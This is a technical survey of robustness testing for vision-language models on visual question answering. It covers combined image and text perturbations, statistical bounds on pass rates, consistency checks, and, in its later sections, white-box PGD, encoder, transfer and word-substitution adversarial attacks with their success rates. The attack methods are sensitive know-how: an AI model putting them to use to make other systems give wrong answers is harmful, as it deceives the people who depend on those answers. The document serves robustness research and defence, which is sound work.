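| Contrast | 15% to 60% up or down | Capital letters | "ultimate" → "ultiMate" |

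This gives 20 altered images and 20 altered questions, or 40 single tests, for each original. Pairing every altered image with every altered question gives 400 joint tests. Each joint test uses the same image file and question text as the corresponding single tests, so only the combination is new.

The question changes are much less likely to alter meaning than those in VLTest because the program never edits numbers, negations, question words or very short words. Two annotators checked 300 altered questions and agreed that all kept their meaning.

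The researchers tested four open models with sampling switched off, collecting about 2.6 million answers. An answer counted only if it was correct and in the short form requested in the prompt. The last three columns include only questions that the model answered correctly in the original form and in all 40 single tests.

| Model | Accuracy: original / single / joint | Questions that passed all single tests | Share of these that failed at least one joint test | Share of their joint tests that failed |
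|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (2.7B) | 41.3% / 40.0% / 38.6% | 145 | 61.4% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.1% / 67.9% / 66.6% | 550 | 21.3% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.5% / 69.4% / 67.3% | 540 | 28.7% | 0.51% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.6% / 74.3% / 73.0% | 658 | 25.8% | 0.42% |

Combining two changes lowers each model's average by only one or two points more than a single change does. But for both Qwen models, more than a quarter of the questions that passed every single-change test failed at least one of the 400 combinations.

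A low failure rate per test can still affect many questions, because each question is tested 400 times. If Qwen2.5-VL's 1,111 failures had been spread at random over all the joint tests, they would have affected about 87% of the questions. They affected only 28.7% because they clustered, with about seven failures per affected question.

With only three kinds of image change and three kinds of question change (144 combinations), the average share fell to 16.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 15.1% for Qwen3-VL.

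The study also compares 40 single tests with 400 joint tests, so we can't tell how many of the same questions would have failed if the researchers had instead run 400 more single tests with new typing errors or noise patterns. The joint failures do come from combining changes, because the model passed with each change alone. But they don't show that joint tests find more fragile questions than an equal number of extra single tests.

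### Are these failures repeatable?

One failure in 400 tests is enough to classify a question as affected, so occasional errors in running or marking the tests could inflate the total. The library contains groups of identical inputs because some edits leave a short question unchanged. Even with sampling off, Qwen2.5-VL gave different answers to the same input in 2,997 of 37,842 such groups (8%). In 619 of those groups, one answer counted as a success and another as a failure.

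The researchers therefore reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models and an equal number of joint tests that had passed, sending one request at a time instead of in batches.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that failed again | 998 of 1,111 (90%) | 993 of 1,098 (90%) |
| Passed tests that now failed | 3 of 1,111 (0.3%) | 7 of 1,098 (0.6%) |
| Affected questions with at least one repeated failure | 151 of 155 | 161 of 170 |
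| As above, with the original and both single tests still correct | 148 of 155 | 157 of 170 |

Counting only the questions in the last row lowers the affected share from 28.7% to 27.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 25.8% to 23.9% for Qwen3-VL, so random variation explains little of the result. The rerun included passed tests only from the same questions as the failures, so we can't tell from it how many apparently unaffected questions would fail on a second run.

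Marking errors are also a concern. Qwen3-4B, a small text-only model from the same family as two of the tested models, marked the answers that didn't exactly match a reference. The researchers reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed only one joint test, where a single marking error would change the classification. They agreed with the marker on 57 (80%). If a fifth of such questions were wrongly classified, Qwen2.5-VL's affected share would fall by a little over one percentage point. However, the researchers were checking their own study, and the 71 failures were not a random sample of the marker's decisions.

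### Discovery and residual failure

Few testers can run 400 combinations per question. Testing only the strongest version of each change reduces the number to 25. *M3-Test* evaluates such shortcuts with two measures. Discovery is the share of affected questions that the shorter test finds. Residual failure is the share of questions that pass the shorter test but fail on at least one of the remaining combinations.

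For Qwen2.5-VL, 540 questions passed all the single tests and 155 of them failed at least one combination. The 25 strongest combinations found 92 of these 155, so

$$\text{discovery}=\frac{92}{155}=59\%,\qquad \text{residual failure}=\frac{155-92}{540-92}=\frac{63}{448}=14.1\%$$

| Model | Discovery, 25 strongest | Residual failure | Discovery, 100 equal-strength | Residual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
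| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64% | 8.8% | 84% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59% | 14.1% | 78% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63% | 11.4% | 78% | 7.0% |

The "equal-strength" test pairs the weakest image changes with the weakest question changes, the second weakest with the second weakest, and so on. It takes four times as many queries and still misses about a fifth of the affected questions for the Qwen models.

Discovery measures how well the shorter test finds problems, but residual failure is more useful for deciding whether to accept its results. Residual failure also depends on how many questions are affected, so a test with 59% discovery would leave a much lower rate if only 2% were.

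A model can pass the strongest combinations and fail weaker ones. For example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" to the original, all 40 single tests and all 25 strongest combinations, but answered "Brown" with the weakest blur and the second-weakest character-recognition errors. This happens partly because the program makes a separate random draw for each strength. A question at strength 4 has more errors than at strength 3, but they may be in different words, so the stronger version may not contain the weaker one. The strongest combinations missed some affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL, and more than half of these failed with the image change at strength 4 and the question change at strength 3. A tester could probably find some of them by generating several random versions at full strength, which *M3-Test* did not try.

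Developers can use the same records to see what changes when they replace one model with another. Qwen2.5-VL passed the original and all 440 variants on 385 questions. Qwen3-VL, the more accurate model overall, failed at least one input on 78 of these. It got 10 wrong in their original form, another 32 only after either the question or the image was changed, and the remaining 36 only after both were changed.

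### Choosing combinations under a query budget

Testers can start with the strongest combinations without earlier results. Another method, common in software testing, is a pairwise covering array. It treats the kind and strength of the image change and of the question change as four settings, and uses a small set of tests that includes every pair of values for any two settings. In *M3-Test*, 25 combinations are enough to cover every pair.

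The researchers compared these with an order learned from other models:

1. Split the images into five groups and set one aside.
2. On the other four, count how many questions failed each of the 400 combinations for the three models other than the one under test.
3. Rank the combinations by that count.
4. Run the highest-ranked combinations on the new model, using the images set aside.

The table gives the share of affected questions that each method found with 25 joint queries per question, skipping duplicate inputs.

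| Order | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest first | 65% | 68% |
| Learned from other models | 80% | 80% |

The covering array spreads its tests evenly over all strengths, but some combinations cause more failures than others. For example, blur with neighbouring-key errors had the highest failure rate for both Qwen models. The learned order puts such combinations first. For Qwen2.5-VL, this reduced residual failure to 7.5%, from 12.3% when the strongest perturbations were tested first.

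With ten queries, testing in the learned order found about 70% of the affected questions, while testing the strongest combinations first found only about 30%. This comparison probably overstates the learned order's advantage. All 25 of the strongest combinations are tied, and the program breaks ties alphabetically, so its first ten tests would cover only two of the five image changes. A tester who mixed the kinds of change would probably find more of the affected questions.

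Testing in the learned order takes few queries only if the earlier results already exist. Testing 300 questions on Qwen2.5-VL took about 12,000 queries, most of them single tests, but collecting the earlier results from the other three models took about 349,000. The method therefore suits developers who test successive models on the same library.

A tester can also search for a damaging combination separately for each input. Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) did this in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* for a related task, in which the model draws a box around each named object. Their program mixes 12 image changes and 8 text changes at adjustable strengths. It starts with 50 random mixtures. In each of up to 100 rounds, it keeps the mixtures that damage the answer most while altering the input least, then combines and varies them.

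Weissl and colleagues ran the search with image changes only, text changes only and both, on four models and four kinds of scene. Changing both hardly ever made a model fail significantly more or less often than changing only the text. But in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and scene, changing both caused failures with significantly smaller text changes. For Qwen3-VL-4B on pictures with a single object, for example, the average text change was about a third smaller when the image could change too.

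When a search can distort the text freely, adding image changes may not cause more failures, but it can cause failures with milder distortions. Some changes were still severe, such as replacing "elephant" with "ella font", and people found the altered inputs clear enough to do the task in only 60% to 76% of assessments, depending on the model.

### Why the two VQA studies report such different rates

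Both VQA studies tested Qwen3-VL-8B. Duan and colleagues found 250 joint failures per 1,000 joint tests, while *M3-Test* found about four. Several differences in method contribute to this sixtyfold gap.

VLTest makes larger changes than *M3-Test*. It can reword a whole question and then replace up to five words, and its image edits alter colours and textures throughout a small picture. *M3-Test* blurs or brightens the picture and misspells a few words. The two studies also screen questions differently. VLTest keeps a question if the model handles each of the two changes in a given combination, even if it fails many other single tests. *M3-Test* excludes a question if the model fails even one of 40 tests, which removes many of the most fragile questions.

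For ordinary camera faults and typing errors, the *M3-Test* results are the better guide, and joint failures are rare on any given input. As with the corruption benchmarks, however, all combinations count equally, so that rate doesn't estimate what users would experience. VLTest is better suited to finding examples for developers to study or repair. Its most common joint failures in VQA were attaching a property to the wrong object and misreading the spatial relations between objects.

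Both papers are recent preprints, and both rely on other models to label answers as wrong. *M3-Test* covers only open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. The only joint-failure rates for commercial models are for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both several generations old, so it is unknown how often the newest commercial models fail this way.

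## What can and cannot be inferred from answers alone?

One confirmed failure proves that a model can fail. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "yes" to the butterfly question and "no" after a two-pixel shift, and repeated calls give the same two answers, the model isn't robust to that shift on that image, even if it passes on other images. But the failure doesn't show how often the model fails, because a tester could have found it on the first try or after trying 10,000 variants.

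### How much does a pass prove?

A pass is weaker evidence, because the tester hasn't tried every input. Suppose an input drawn at random makes the model fail with probability $p$. The chance that the model passes on all of $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=-2.996\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

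The last step uses $\ln(1-p)\approx-p$, which holds when $p$ is small. After 300 tests with no failures, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true failure rate were higher, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) derives it from the same formula and notes that animal facilities use such zero-failure tests to check for disease. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to tests that try to get harmful outputs from AI models. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful output, the bound is 0.57%. The paper also calculates that a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in a set.

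The bound holds only if the draws are independent. If each photograph's variants all pass or fail together, 30 photographs with ten variants each count as only 30 draws, and the bound is about 10%. The bound is also invalid if the tester tries many models and applies it only to those that pass, because among 20 models that each fail on 1% of inputs, about one would pass 300 tests by luck.

The bound applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. Suppose the 300 photographs all show daytime scenes, but a tenth of users' photographs show night scenes. The model might fail on every night scene, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. Similarly, some questions in *M3-Test* passed a short list of perturbations but failed on others.

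The bound also does not apply to inputs that an attacker chooses. If one in a million possible small changes to a photograph makes the model fail, a tester who tries 300 random changes will almost certainly see no failures, and the 1% bound will be correct for random changes. But an attacker who finds a damaging change can use it every time. Finding such changes requires a worst-case search.

A test can bound only the rate of failures it can detect. If a tester compares answers without knowing which are correct, 300 unchanged answers put an upper bound on how often the perturbation changes the model's answer, but not on how often the answer is wrong.

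### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can learn something about what causes a model's answers by changing one part of the input and keeping the rest fixed. Testers often suspect that a VQA model answers from the question alone. Bananas are usually yellow, for example, so a model could answer "What colour is the banana?" without using the image.

| Change | New answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
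| Replace the image with a blank one | "Yellow" | The question alone is enough to produce this answer |
| Show a green banana | "Green" | The model used the image |
| Show a green banana | "Yellow" | The model relied on what bananas usually look like |
| Ask about the blue plate instead | "Yellow" | The model did not use the changed word |

Answering "yellow" for a blank image doesn't prove that the model ignores real images, since it may guess only when the image is blank. The green banana is a better test because the question suggests "yellow" while the image shows green. If the model still answers "yellow", it may simply have trouble recognizing that shade of green, so the tester should also ask about a green cup in the same light.

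Stoikou, Lymperaiou and Stamou (2023), in *Knowledge-Based Counterfactual Queries for Visual Question Answering*, changed the question instead. They replaced or deleted one word at a time and recorded how ViLT responded. Such edits are called counterfactual because they test what the model would have answered if the question had been different. WordNet, a database of word meanings, supplied the replacements for nouns and verbs. These are some of the results on VQA v2:

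| Change to the question | Example | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to synonym | "see" → "watch" | 76.8% | 64.1% |
| Noun to a more general one | "dog" → "canine" | 75.2% | 60.8% |
| Noun to a related one | "dog" → "wolf" | 76.9% | 54.0% |
| Colour to a very different one | "white" → "black" | 69.6% | 45.8% |
| Noun deleted | "the white small dog" → "the white small" | 76.9% | 59.1% |

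These accuracies are hard to interpret because Stoikou and colleagues appear to have marked every answer against the original reference, even when the edit should have changed the answer. For example, ViLT answered "6" when asked how many glasses had red wine, and "0" when "red" was changed to "gold". The second answer is reasonable, but this scoring would mark it wrong.

After the program deleted a random noun, 59.1% of answers still matched the reference. Stoikou and colleagues point out that a person would often give the same answer too, since the main object in the picture usually makes the meaning clear. Many of the questions also have yes/no answers, which a model can often guess. The matching answers therefore do not necessarily mean that ViLT paid little attention to the missing nouns.

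Some individual examples are more informative, and they suggest that the same model can rely on the question in one case and on the image in another. ViLT gave the colour of a horse as "brown". When "zebra" replaced "horse" in the question, it answered "black and white", which probably came from the word "zebra" and not from the picture. In another example, it identified the bird on a man's bike as a parrot, and it gave the same answer when the question was changed to ask about the man's truck, although there was no truck. It seems to have relied on the picture and ignored the changed word.

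Stoikou and colleagues also propose general rules, such as that ViLT's answer tends to stay the same when another colour replaces "gray" or "silver". They don't report how many questions support each rule, so the rules are better treated as hypotheses for a larger test.

### What controlled comparisons leave open

A controlled comparison can show which part of the input matters, but not which part of the system failed. Suppose a model misreads a shop sign after a slight blur. The same wrong answer could result if the preprocessing software shrank the sign until it was illegible, if the image encoder lost the letters, or if the language model received the letters but output a more common word.

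Simpler questions can help locate the source of an error. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested three open VLMs on questions about charts and also asked for the individual values each answer depended on. In about four fifths of cases, the model misread at least one value. Cases where it read every value correctly but still gave a wrong final answer were rare. This suggests that the main problem was reading the chart, not reasoning about it. But they didn't check how reliable the extra questions were, and a misread value could still come from the preprocessing, the encoder or the language model.

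The provider of a commercial service may change the model during the test. Suppose a tester runs the original inputs on Monday and the variants on Friday, and in between the provider installs an update that changes 5% of answers. The tester will measure a flip rate of about 5% even if the perturbation has no effect. Alternating between originals and variants avoids most of this problem, and rerunning some originals at the end helps reveal an update. With an open model, the tester can use the same copy of the weights throughout.

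The tester's own software can also be at fault. Khanbayov and Kurban wanted to draw each chart in several styles, using two plotting programs. A space in a folder name stopped one from working, and their code used the other for every chart without warning. The images therefore varied much less than intended, which reversed one of the study's main results for all three models. They found the cause only when they tried to measure the effect of the plotting program and saw that every chart came from the same one.

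### How answers shift when only the image gets worse

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (November 2025) tested 13 open VLMs on multiple-choice questions, changing the image but not the question, the options or their order. They began with 4,000 questions from six benchmarks, ran three small VLMs on corrupted versions, and kept 849 varied questions on which those models' answers tended to change. They then applied 19 corruptions at five severities to each image, which gave 80,655 corrupted inputs. They counted the option with the highest score as the model's answer, so there was no random sampling.

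| Answer to the original image | Answer to the corrupted image | Share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% |

Corruption made 23.2% of the right answers wrong and 10.0% of the wrong answers right. Accuracy fell by only 7.2 points, from 52.0% to 44.7%, although 16.9% of answers changed between right and wrong. Blur most often turned right answers wrong, which suggests that the models need fine detail. Sui and colleagues note, however, that this doesn't prove what went wrong inside the models.

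Answers that change from wrong to right when the image is corrupted don't show that corruption helps, because a model forced to guess among four options will correct a quarter of its wrong answers by luck. If a model guessed on 31% of questions, about 23% of its right answers would become wrong and 8% of its wrong answers would become right, which is close to what Sui and colleagues found. They selected questions that were sensitive to corruption, so the 23.2% of right answers that became wrong is not an estimate for ordinary questions.

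The models' scores were also used to look for changes that don't show in the answers. When an answer stayed right, the probability of the chosen option fell by 1.9 percentage points on average. This average drop is small, but the probability may have fallen much more for some individual answers.

A tester without access to scores can estimate them by asking the same question many times with sampling on and counting how often each answer appears. Sui and colleagues compared these estimates with real scores for Qwen3-VL-Plus, using 100 questions and one corruption. Their measure of reliability, which combines confidence and correctness, fell by 0.036 with repeated sampling and by 0.037 with the real scores. Repeated sampling could therefore replace the scores in this test, but it takes many more calls.

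### Consistency as a warning sign

Someone who uses a VQA model usually doesn't know the correct answer, but may want to know when to distrust the model's. In selective VQA, the system can decline to answer. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, tested whether inconsistent answers could help it decide when to do so:

1. Ask the model the question and record its answer.
2. Give the image and that answer to a second, smaller network, which writes up to five questions that the answer would fit.
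3. Ask the model these new questions.
4. Count how often it gives the original answer.

The second network needs no access to the first model's weights. Consistency was still informative even though the second network's questions are often poor rewordings. Given the answer "water" and a picture of a surfer, for example, it generated "where is the surfboard?"

Khan and Fu tested the method on VQA v2, OK-VQA (questions that require outside knowledge) and AdVQA (questions people wrote to fool models). The error rates below are for BLIP and follow from the published tables.

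| Dataset | Error rate, all questions | Error rate when all five answers matched the original |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | Just over 14% | 8% to 9% |
| OK-VQA | Over 45% | 40% to 45% |
| AdVQA | Just over 56% | 50% to 55% |

Answers with full agreement were more likely to be right on all three datasets, but on AdVQA more than half of them were still wrong. The method therefore works least well on the questions where a warning would be most useful.

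BLIP's own confidence had a similar weakness. On VQA v2, BLIP was almost always right on the questions that remained after the system rejected the 40% with the lowest confidence. On the other two datasets, about 40% of the remaining answers were wrong even after the system rejected half the questions.

Khan and Fu also combined agreement with confidence. On OK-VQA questions with full agreement, BLIP could answer 44% at a 20% error rate, using its confidence to choose which ones. These questions made up only about 40% of the dataset, so BLIP could answer about 18% of all questions this way, compared with 25% at the same error rate using confidence alone. Requiring full agreement is therefore mainly useful when the tester can't see confidence scores.

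Later studies also support treating inconsistent answers as a warning sign. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that 91% of answers that stayed the same through every change were right. Khanbayov and Kurban drew each chart in eight styles from the same data, so the correct answer could not change, and measured how many of the eight answers agreed. They compared this agreement with the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer. The scores below are the chance that each measure ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

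| Model | Agreement across styles | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.864 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.907 | 0.875 |

Agreement across changed inputs was clearly better for two models and about equal for the third. It was also a better guide than agreement across eight sampled answers to the same image, by 0.10 on average, so changing the input gives more information than asking again. But the charts were synthetic, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

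Agreement may have a further advantage for models that reason before they answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning raised the models' token-level confidence whether or not the answer was right, because the written reasoning had already reached a conclusion. Agreement between answers remained a good guide to correctness and often became a better one.

Training a model to agree with itself can make agreement a worse guide to accuracy. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers, without checking whether they were correct. On chart types left out of training, agreement rose in all five runs, while the accuracy of single answers fell by 8 to 19 points.

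### Why a model can be consistently wrong

Consistency tests work best when a model's mistakes vary. A model that can't tell a leopard from a jaguar may answer "leopard" for every crop of the image and every wording of the question, because the same gap in its knowledge affects every answer.

The number of plausible wrong answers matters too. If a model's errors on a question spread evenly over three wrong answers, each makes up at most a third of its answers, so any answer with a larger share must be right. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, and the model can give it every time, so no level of agreement can guarantee that the answer is right.

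Some of these stable errors show up when the tester makes a change that should alter the answer. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) works out which errors a given change can reveal. Suppose the correct value of a bar in a chart is 40. One model always reads 10 too high, and a second always reads double. The tester doesn't know the correct value, so each expected answer below is based on the model's first answer, which is 50 for the first model and 80 for the second.

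| Change to the chart | Correct value | Model that adds 10: expected / given | Model that doubles: expected / given |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours | 40 | 50 / 50 | 80 / 80 |
| Double every value | 80 | 100 / 90 | 160 / 160 |
| Add 20 to every value | 60 | 70 / 70 | 100 / 120 |

If one model's answers are always 10 too high and another's are always double the correct value, changing the image's colours reveals neither error, because the answers stay the same. Doubling the true values reveals the added 10, because the first model's answers don't double. Adding 20 to the true values reveals the doubling, because the second model's answers rise by 40. An error stays hidden when applying the change and then the error gives the same result as applying them in the opposite order.

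Together, the two numerical changes can reveal every error of the form $e(a)=\alpha a+\beta$, where $a$ is the correct value. If the tester multiplies the data by $c$, the given and expected answers differ by

$$e(ca)-c\,e(a)=\beta(1-c)$$

and if the tester adds $\delta$, they differ by

$$e(a+\delta)-\big(e(a)+\delta\big)=\delta(\alpha-1)$$

If $c\neq1$ and $\delta\neq0$, both differences are zero only when $\beta=0$ and $\alpha=1$, so the model reads the value correctly. This assumes that the model makes the same error both times and that the tester counts any difference, however small. Khanbayov and Kurban allowed a 5% difference for numerical answers, so small errors could pass.

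In a test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 900 questions about charts, the model's answer was wrong on 97 (10.8%) even though at least three quarters of its answers to restyled versions agreed. Changes to the data flagged 53.6% of these stable errors, but also flagged 14% of correct answers. For 28.9% of the stable errors, none of the changes tested produced an unexpected answer.

Errors in which a model confuses labels are especially hard to catch. If a model always mixes up "rent" and "food", swapping those two labels on the chart also swaps its answers, as the tester expects. If every label is instead moved by one position, the model's answers no longer change as expected. On 150 charts with six categories, moving every label flagged 44.0% of label errors, compared with 5.3% for swapping two labels.

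A model that always counts one too many would pass MetaVQA's Removal+ test, because it would answer "six" for a photograph of five sheep and "five" after one sheep was covered. It would fail the partition test, because its separate counts of people and giraffes would add up to two too many, while its combined count would be only one too many.

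## How do black-box tests compare with white-box attacks?

A black-box test estimates how often plausible changes, such as a slight crop or a typo, make a model fail. A white-box attack searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit, even if that change is unlikely in ordinary use.

Let $f(x,q)$ be the model's answer to question $q$ about image $x$, and $y$ the correct answer. A tester who draws image changes $T$ from some collection $D$ of realistic ones estimates the probability

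$$\Pr_{T\sim D}\big[f(T(x),q)\neq y\big]$$

An attacker looks for any pattern $\delta$, added to the pixels, that satisfies

$$f(x+\delta,q)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The symbol $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a bound of $\varepsilon=1/255$ lets each one rise or fall by one level, which people can't see. Even changes of 8/255 are hard to notice.

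### How the attack finds a damaging image

Trying every pattern of pixel changes is impossible. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. If each value can rise by one level, fall by one level or stay the same, the number of possible images has more than 71,000 digits.

The attacker uses the gradient instead. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, make the correct answer as improbable as they can within the bound. For an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$, this means solving

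$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},q,x+\delta)$$

The gradient is a list with one number for each colour value, giving how much the sum would change if that value rose slightly. Projected gradient ascent changes the image a little in the direction that increases the sum. It then moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest edge, recalculates the gradient and repeats. (Most papers call the method projected gradient descent, or PGD, because the same procedure can minimise a quantity. APGD is a version that adjusts its own step size.)

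This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer in advance and makes it as probable as possible.

### How much the gradient helps

A linear model illustrates the advantage. Suppose the score for the correct answer is a weighted sum of $n$ colour values, $s=\sum_i w_i x_i$, with some weights equal to $w$ and the others to $-w$.

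An attacker who knows the weights lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one, always by $\varepsilon$. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, so it falls by $n\varepsilon w$. If a tester instead chooses up or down at random for each value, most of the changes cancel out. The total effect averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon w$. The ratio between the two is

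$$\frac{n\varepsilon w}{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon w}=\sqrt{n}=\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$$

The gradient-aligned change therefore moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random change of the same size per pixel. To match an aligned change of one level, random noise would typically have to alter every value by 388 levels, but a value can change by at most 255. Trying more random patterns barely helps, because fewer than one in a million would move the score even 1.3% as far as the aligned change. The advantage grows with the size of the input, and the same formula gives a factor of 582 for LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel images.

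Unlike this model, real networks have weights of different sizes, so the ratio becomes $\sum_i|w_i|/\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. This is about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve, and 1 if the score depends on a single colour value. Real networks also aren't linear, so the gradient changes with the image, which is why attackers recalculate it many times.

Realistic perturbations aren't much like random noise either. A blur changes neighbouring pixels together and can remove the detail that the question is about. The figure of 388 therefore measures how an attack compares with random noise, not how much more damaging it is than a blur or a crop.

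### White-box results up to 2023

In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran targeted attacks on two VQA models: MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge, and N2NMN, which assembles a different network for each question. The attacks could change the image by up to 20 levels per colour value (root mean square), and the average change was under 10.

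On 100 hand-picked cases, every attack succeeded on both models. In one case, both models had correctly based their answer for the original picture on a stop sign. The altered picture shifted their attention to a street sign, and they answered that it was a one-way sign. On a larger set of 30,000 combinations of image, question and wrong answer, the attacks succeeded 94% to 96% of the time.

The success of a targeted attack depended much more on the question and the chosen answer than on the image. Xu and colleagues tried each of ten question-answer pairs on 5,000 images. The attack worked on every image for nine of the pairs and on none for the tenth. When the chosen answer didn't suit the question, such as a number for a question about colour, the success rate fell to 7.8% for MCB and 4.6% for N2NMN. The models had learned which answers go with which questions, and changing the image rarely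 overcame that. An untargeted attack avoids this problem because any wrong answer counts as a success.

Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo, an open VLM with nine billion parameters, using much smaller changes. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) attacked only the image encoder, which takes much less computation than calculating gradients through the whole model. They altered the picture so that the encoder misclassified it, then gave it to the VLM with an ordinary question.

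| Study | Model and questions | Bound | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and Hein | OpenFlamingo, OK-VQA | 1/255 | 34.7% | 1.9% |
| | OpenFlamingo, OK-VQA | 4/255 | 34.7% | 1.1% |
| | OpenFlamingo, VizWiz | 1/255 | 17.9% | 3.1% |
| Cui and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B, VQA v2 | 8/255 | 78.4% | 64.4% |
| | BLIP-2, VQA v2 | 8/255 | 66.9% | 50.6% |
| | InstructBLIP, VQA v2 | 8/255 | 76.1% | 56.3% |

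OpenFlamingo gave almost no correct answers under attack, while LLaVA-1.5 lost only 14 points under a bound eight times as large. The two studies used different models and questions, but the main reason is probably that the encoder attack used on LLaVA had a different aim. For a picture of two sheep, it moved the encoder's output away from "a photo of a sheep". LLaVA then misidentified the animals but still answered questions about other parts of the scene. Across VQA v2, accuracy fell most on questions about what an object, room or colour was, and much less on questions beginning with words like "Is" or "Has".

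The encoder's accuracy poorly predicted how much an attack harmed LLaVA's answers. Encoder accuracy fell from 89.2% to 31.0% in the LLaVA test in the table. Under a different attack method with stronger settings, it fell to 0.04%, yet LLaVA still answered 75.2% of the questions correctly. These figures are useful for judging low-compute attacks on the encoder, but they don't show how LLaVA would do against an attack on the whole model.

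### Newer models and robust encoders

In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran untargeted PGD attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, using a subset of VQA v2. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on the original images but lost less accuracy under attack, particularly when the attack could make larger changes. Fox and colleagues conclude that a model with higher benchmark accuracy isn't necessarily more robust to attack. But Llama 3.2 Vision had fewer correct answers to lose, so its smaller drop is only weak evidence that its vision is more robust.

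*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests LLaVA-1.5 and two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. It scores their outputs with BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity on which 1 is a perfect match. As the permitted change grew from 0.002 to 0.005, one attack on Qwen2.5-VL lowered BERTScore precision from 0.896 to 0.847, while another left it above 0.93 at every size. A tester who had run only the second attack would have judged the model much more robust. Text similarity is a poor substitute for VQA accuracy, since "The car is red" and "The car is blue" are similar sentences but give different answers.

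The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to give the right output anyway. Most earlier work applied this to the image encoder alone and kept its output close to the original's, so that the new encoder would fit into an existing VLM. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that staying close to the original limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead trained a LLaVA model around encoders that had already been adversarially trained on a very large set of images and captions.

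Under strong attacks, VQA accuracy was 11.7% higher on average than with the plug-in encoders. Training the rest of the model on attacked images added another 4.3%. But when Malik and colleagues used the same training on a VLM with an ordinary encoder, the model performed worse on both clean and attacked images. The language model apparently can't learn to compensate for unreliable encoder output.

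Nearly all of this evidence comes from LLaVA and other fairly small open models, since the weights of commercial models are usually private.

### Between sampling and gradients

Transfer attacks can find failures without the target model's weights. Xu and colleagues found that 79 of 100 images computed for MCB also fooled N2NMN, and 60 of 100 computed for N2NMN also fooled MCB. Both models got their image features from ResNet-152, and Xu and colleagues think this explains the high rates. Transfer between models with different encoders may be much less reliable.

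An attacker can also search the wording of the question. Yu and Rieser (2023), in *Adversarial Textual Robustness of Visual Dialog*, did this for ten models that answer a series of questions about an image by ranking 100 candidate answers:

1. Delete each word in turn and see how much the model's prediction changes.
2. Take the word that mattered most and list similar words that could replace it.
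3. Discard replacements that are the wrong part of speech or make the question too different in meaning.
4. Try the rest until the model's first choice is no longer the correct answer.

One version of the search needed about five queries per question and lowered the share of correct first choices by 9.6% to 18.0%, relative to the original share. A slower version needed about 20 queries and lowered it by 12.2% to 22.5%.

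Guidance helped surprisingly little. For one model, replacing the most influential word lowered the share by 9.6%, and replacing a random word lowered it by 7.6%. This difference is much smaller than the factor of 388 in the linear example. An image has 150,528 colour values to adjust, whereas a question has about six words, some of which the search does not change, so random choices often include a good one.

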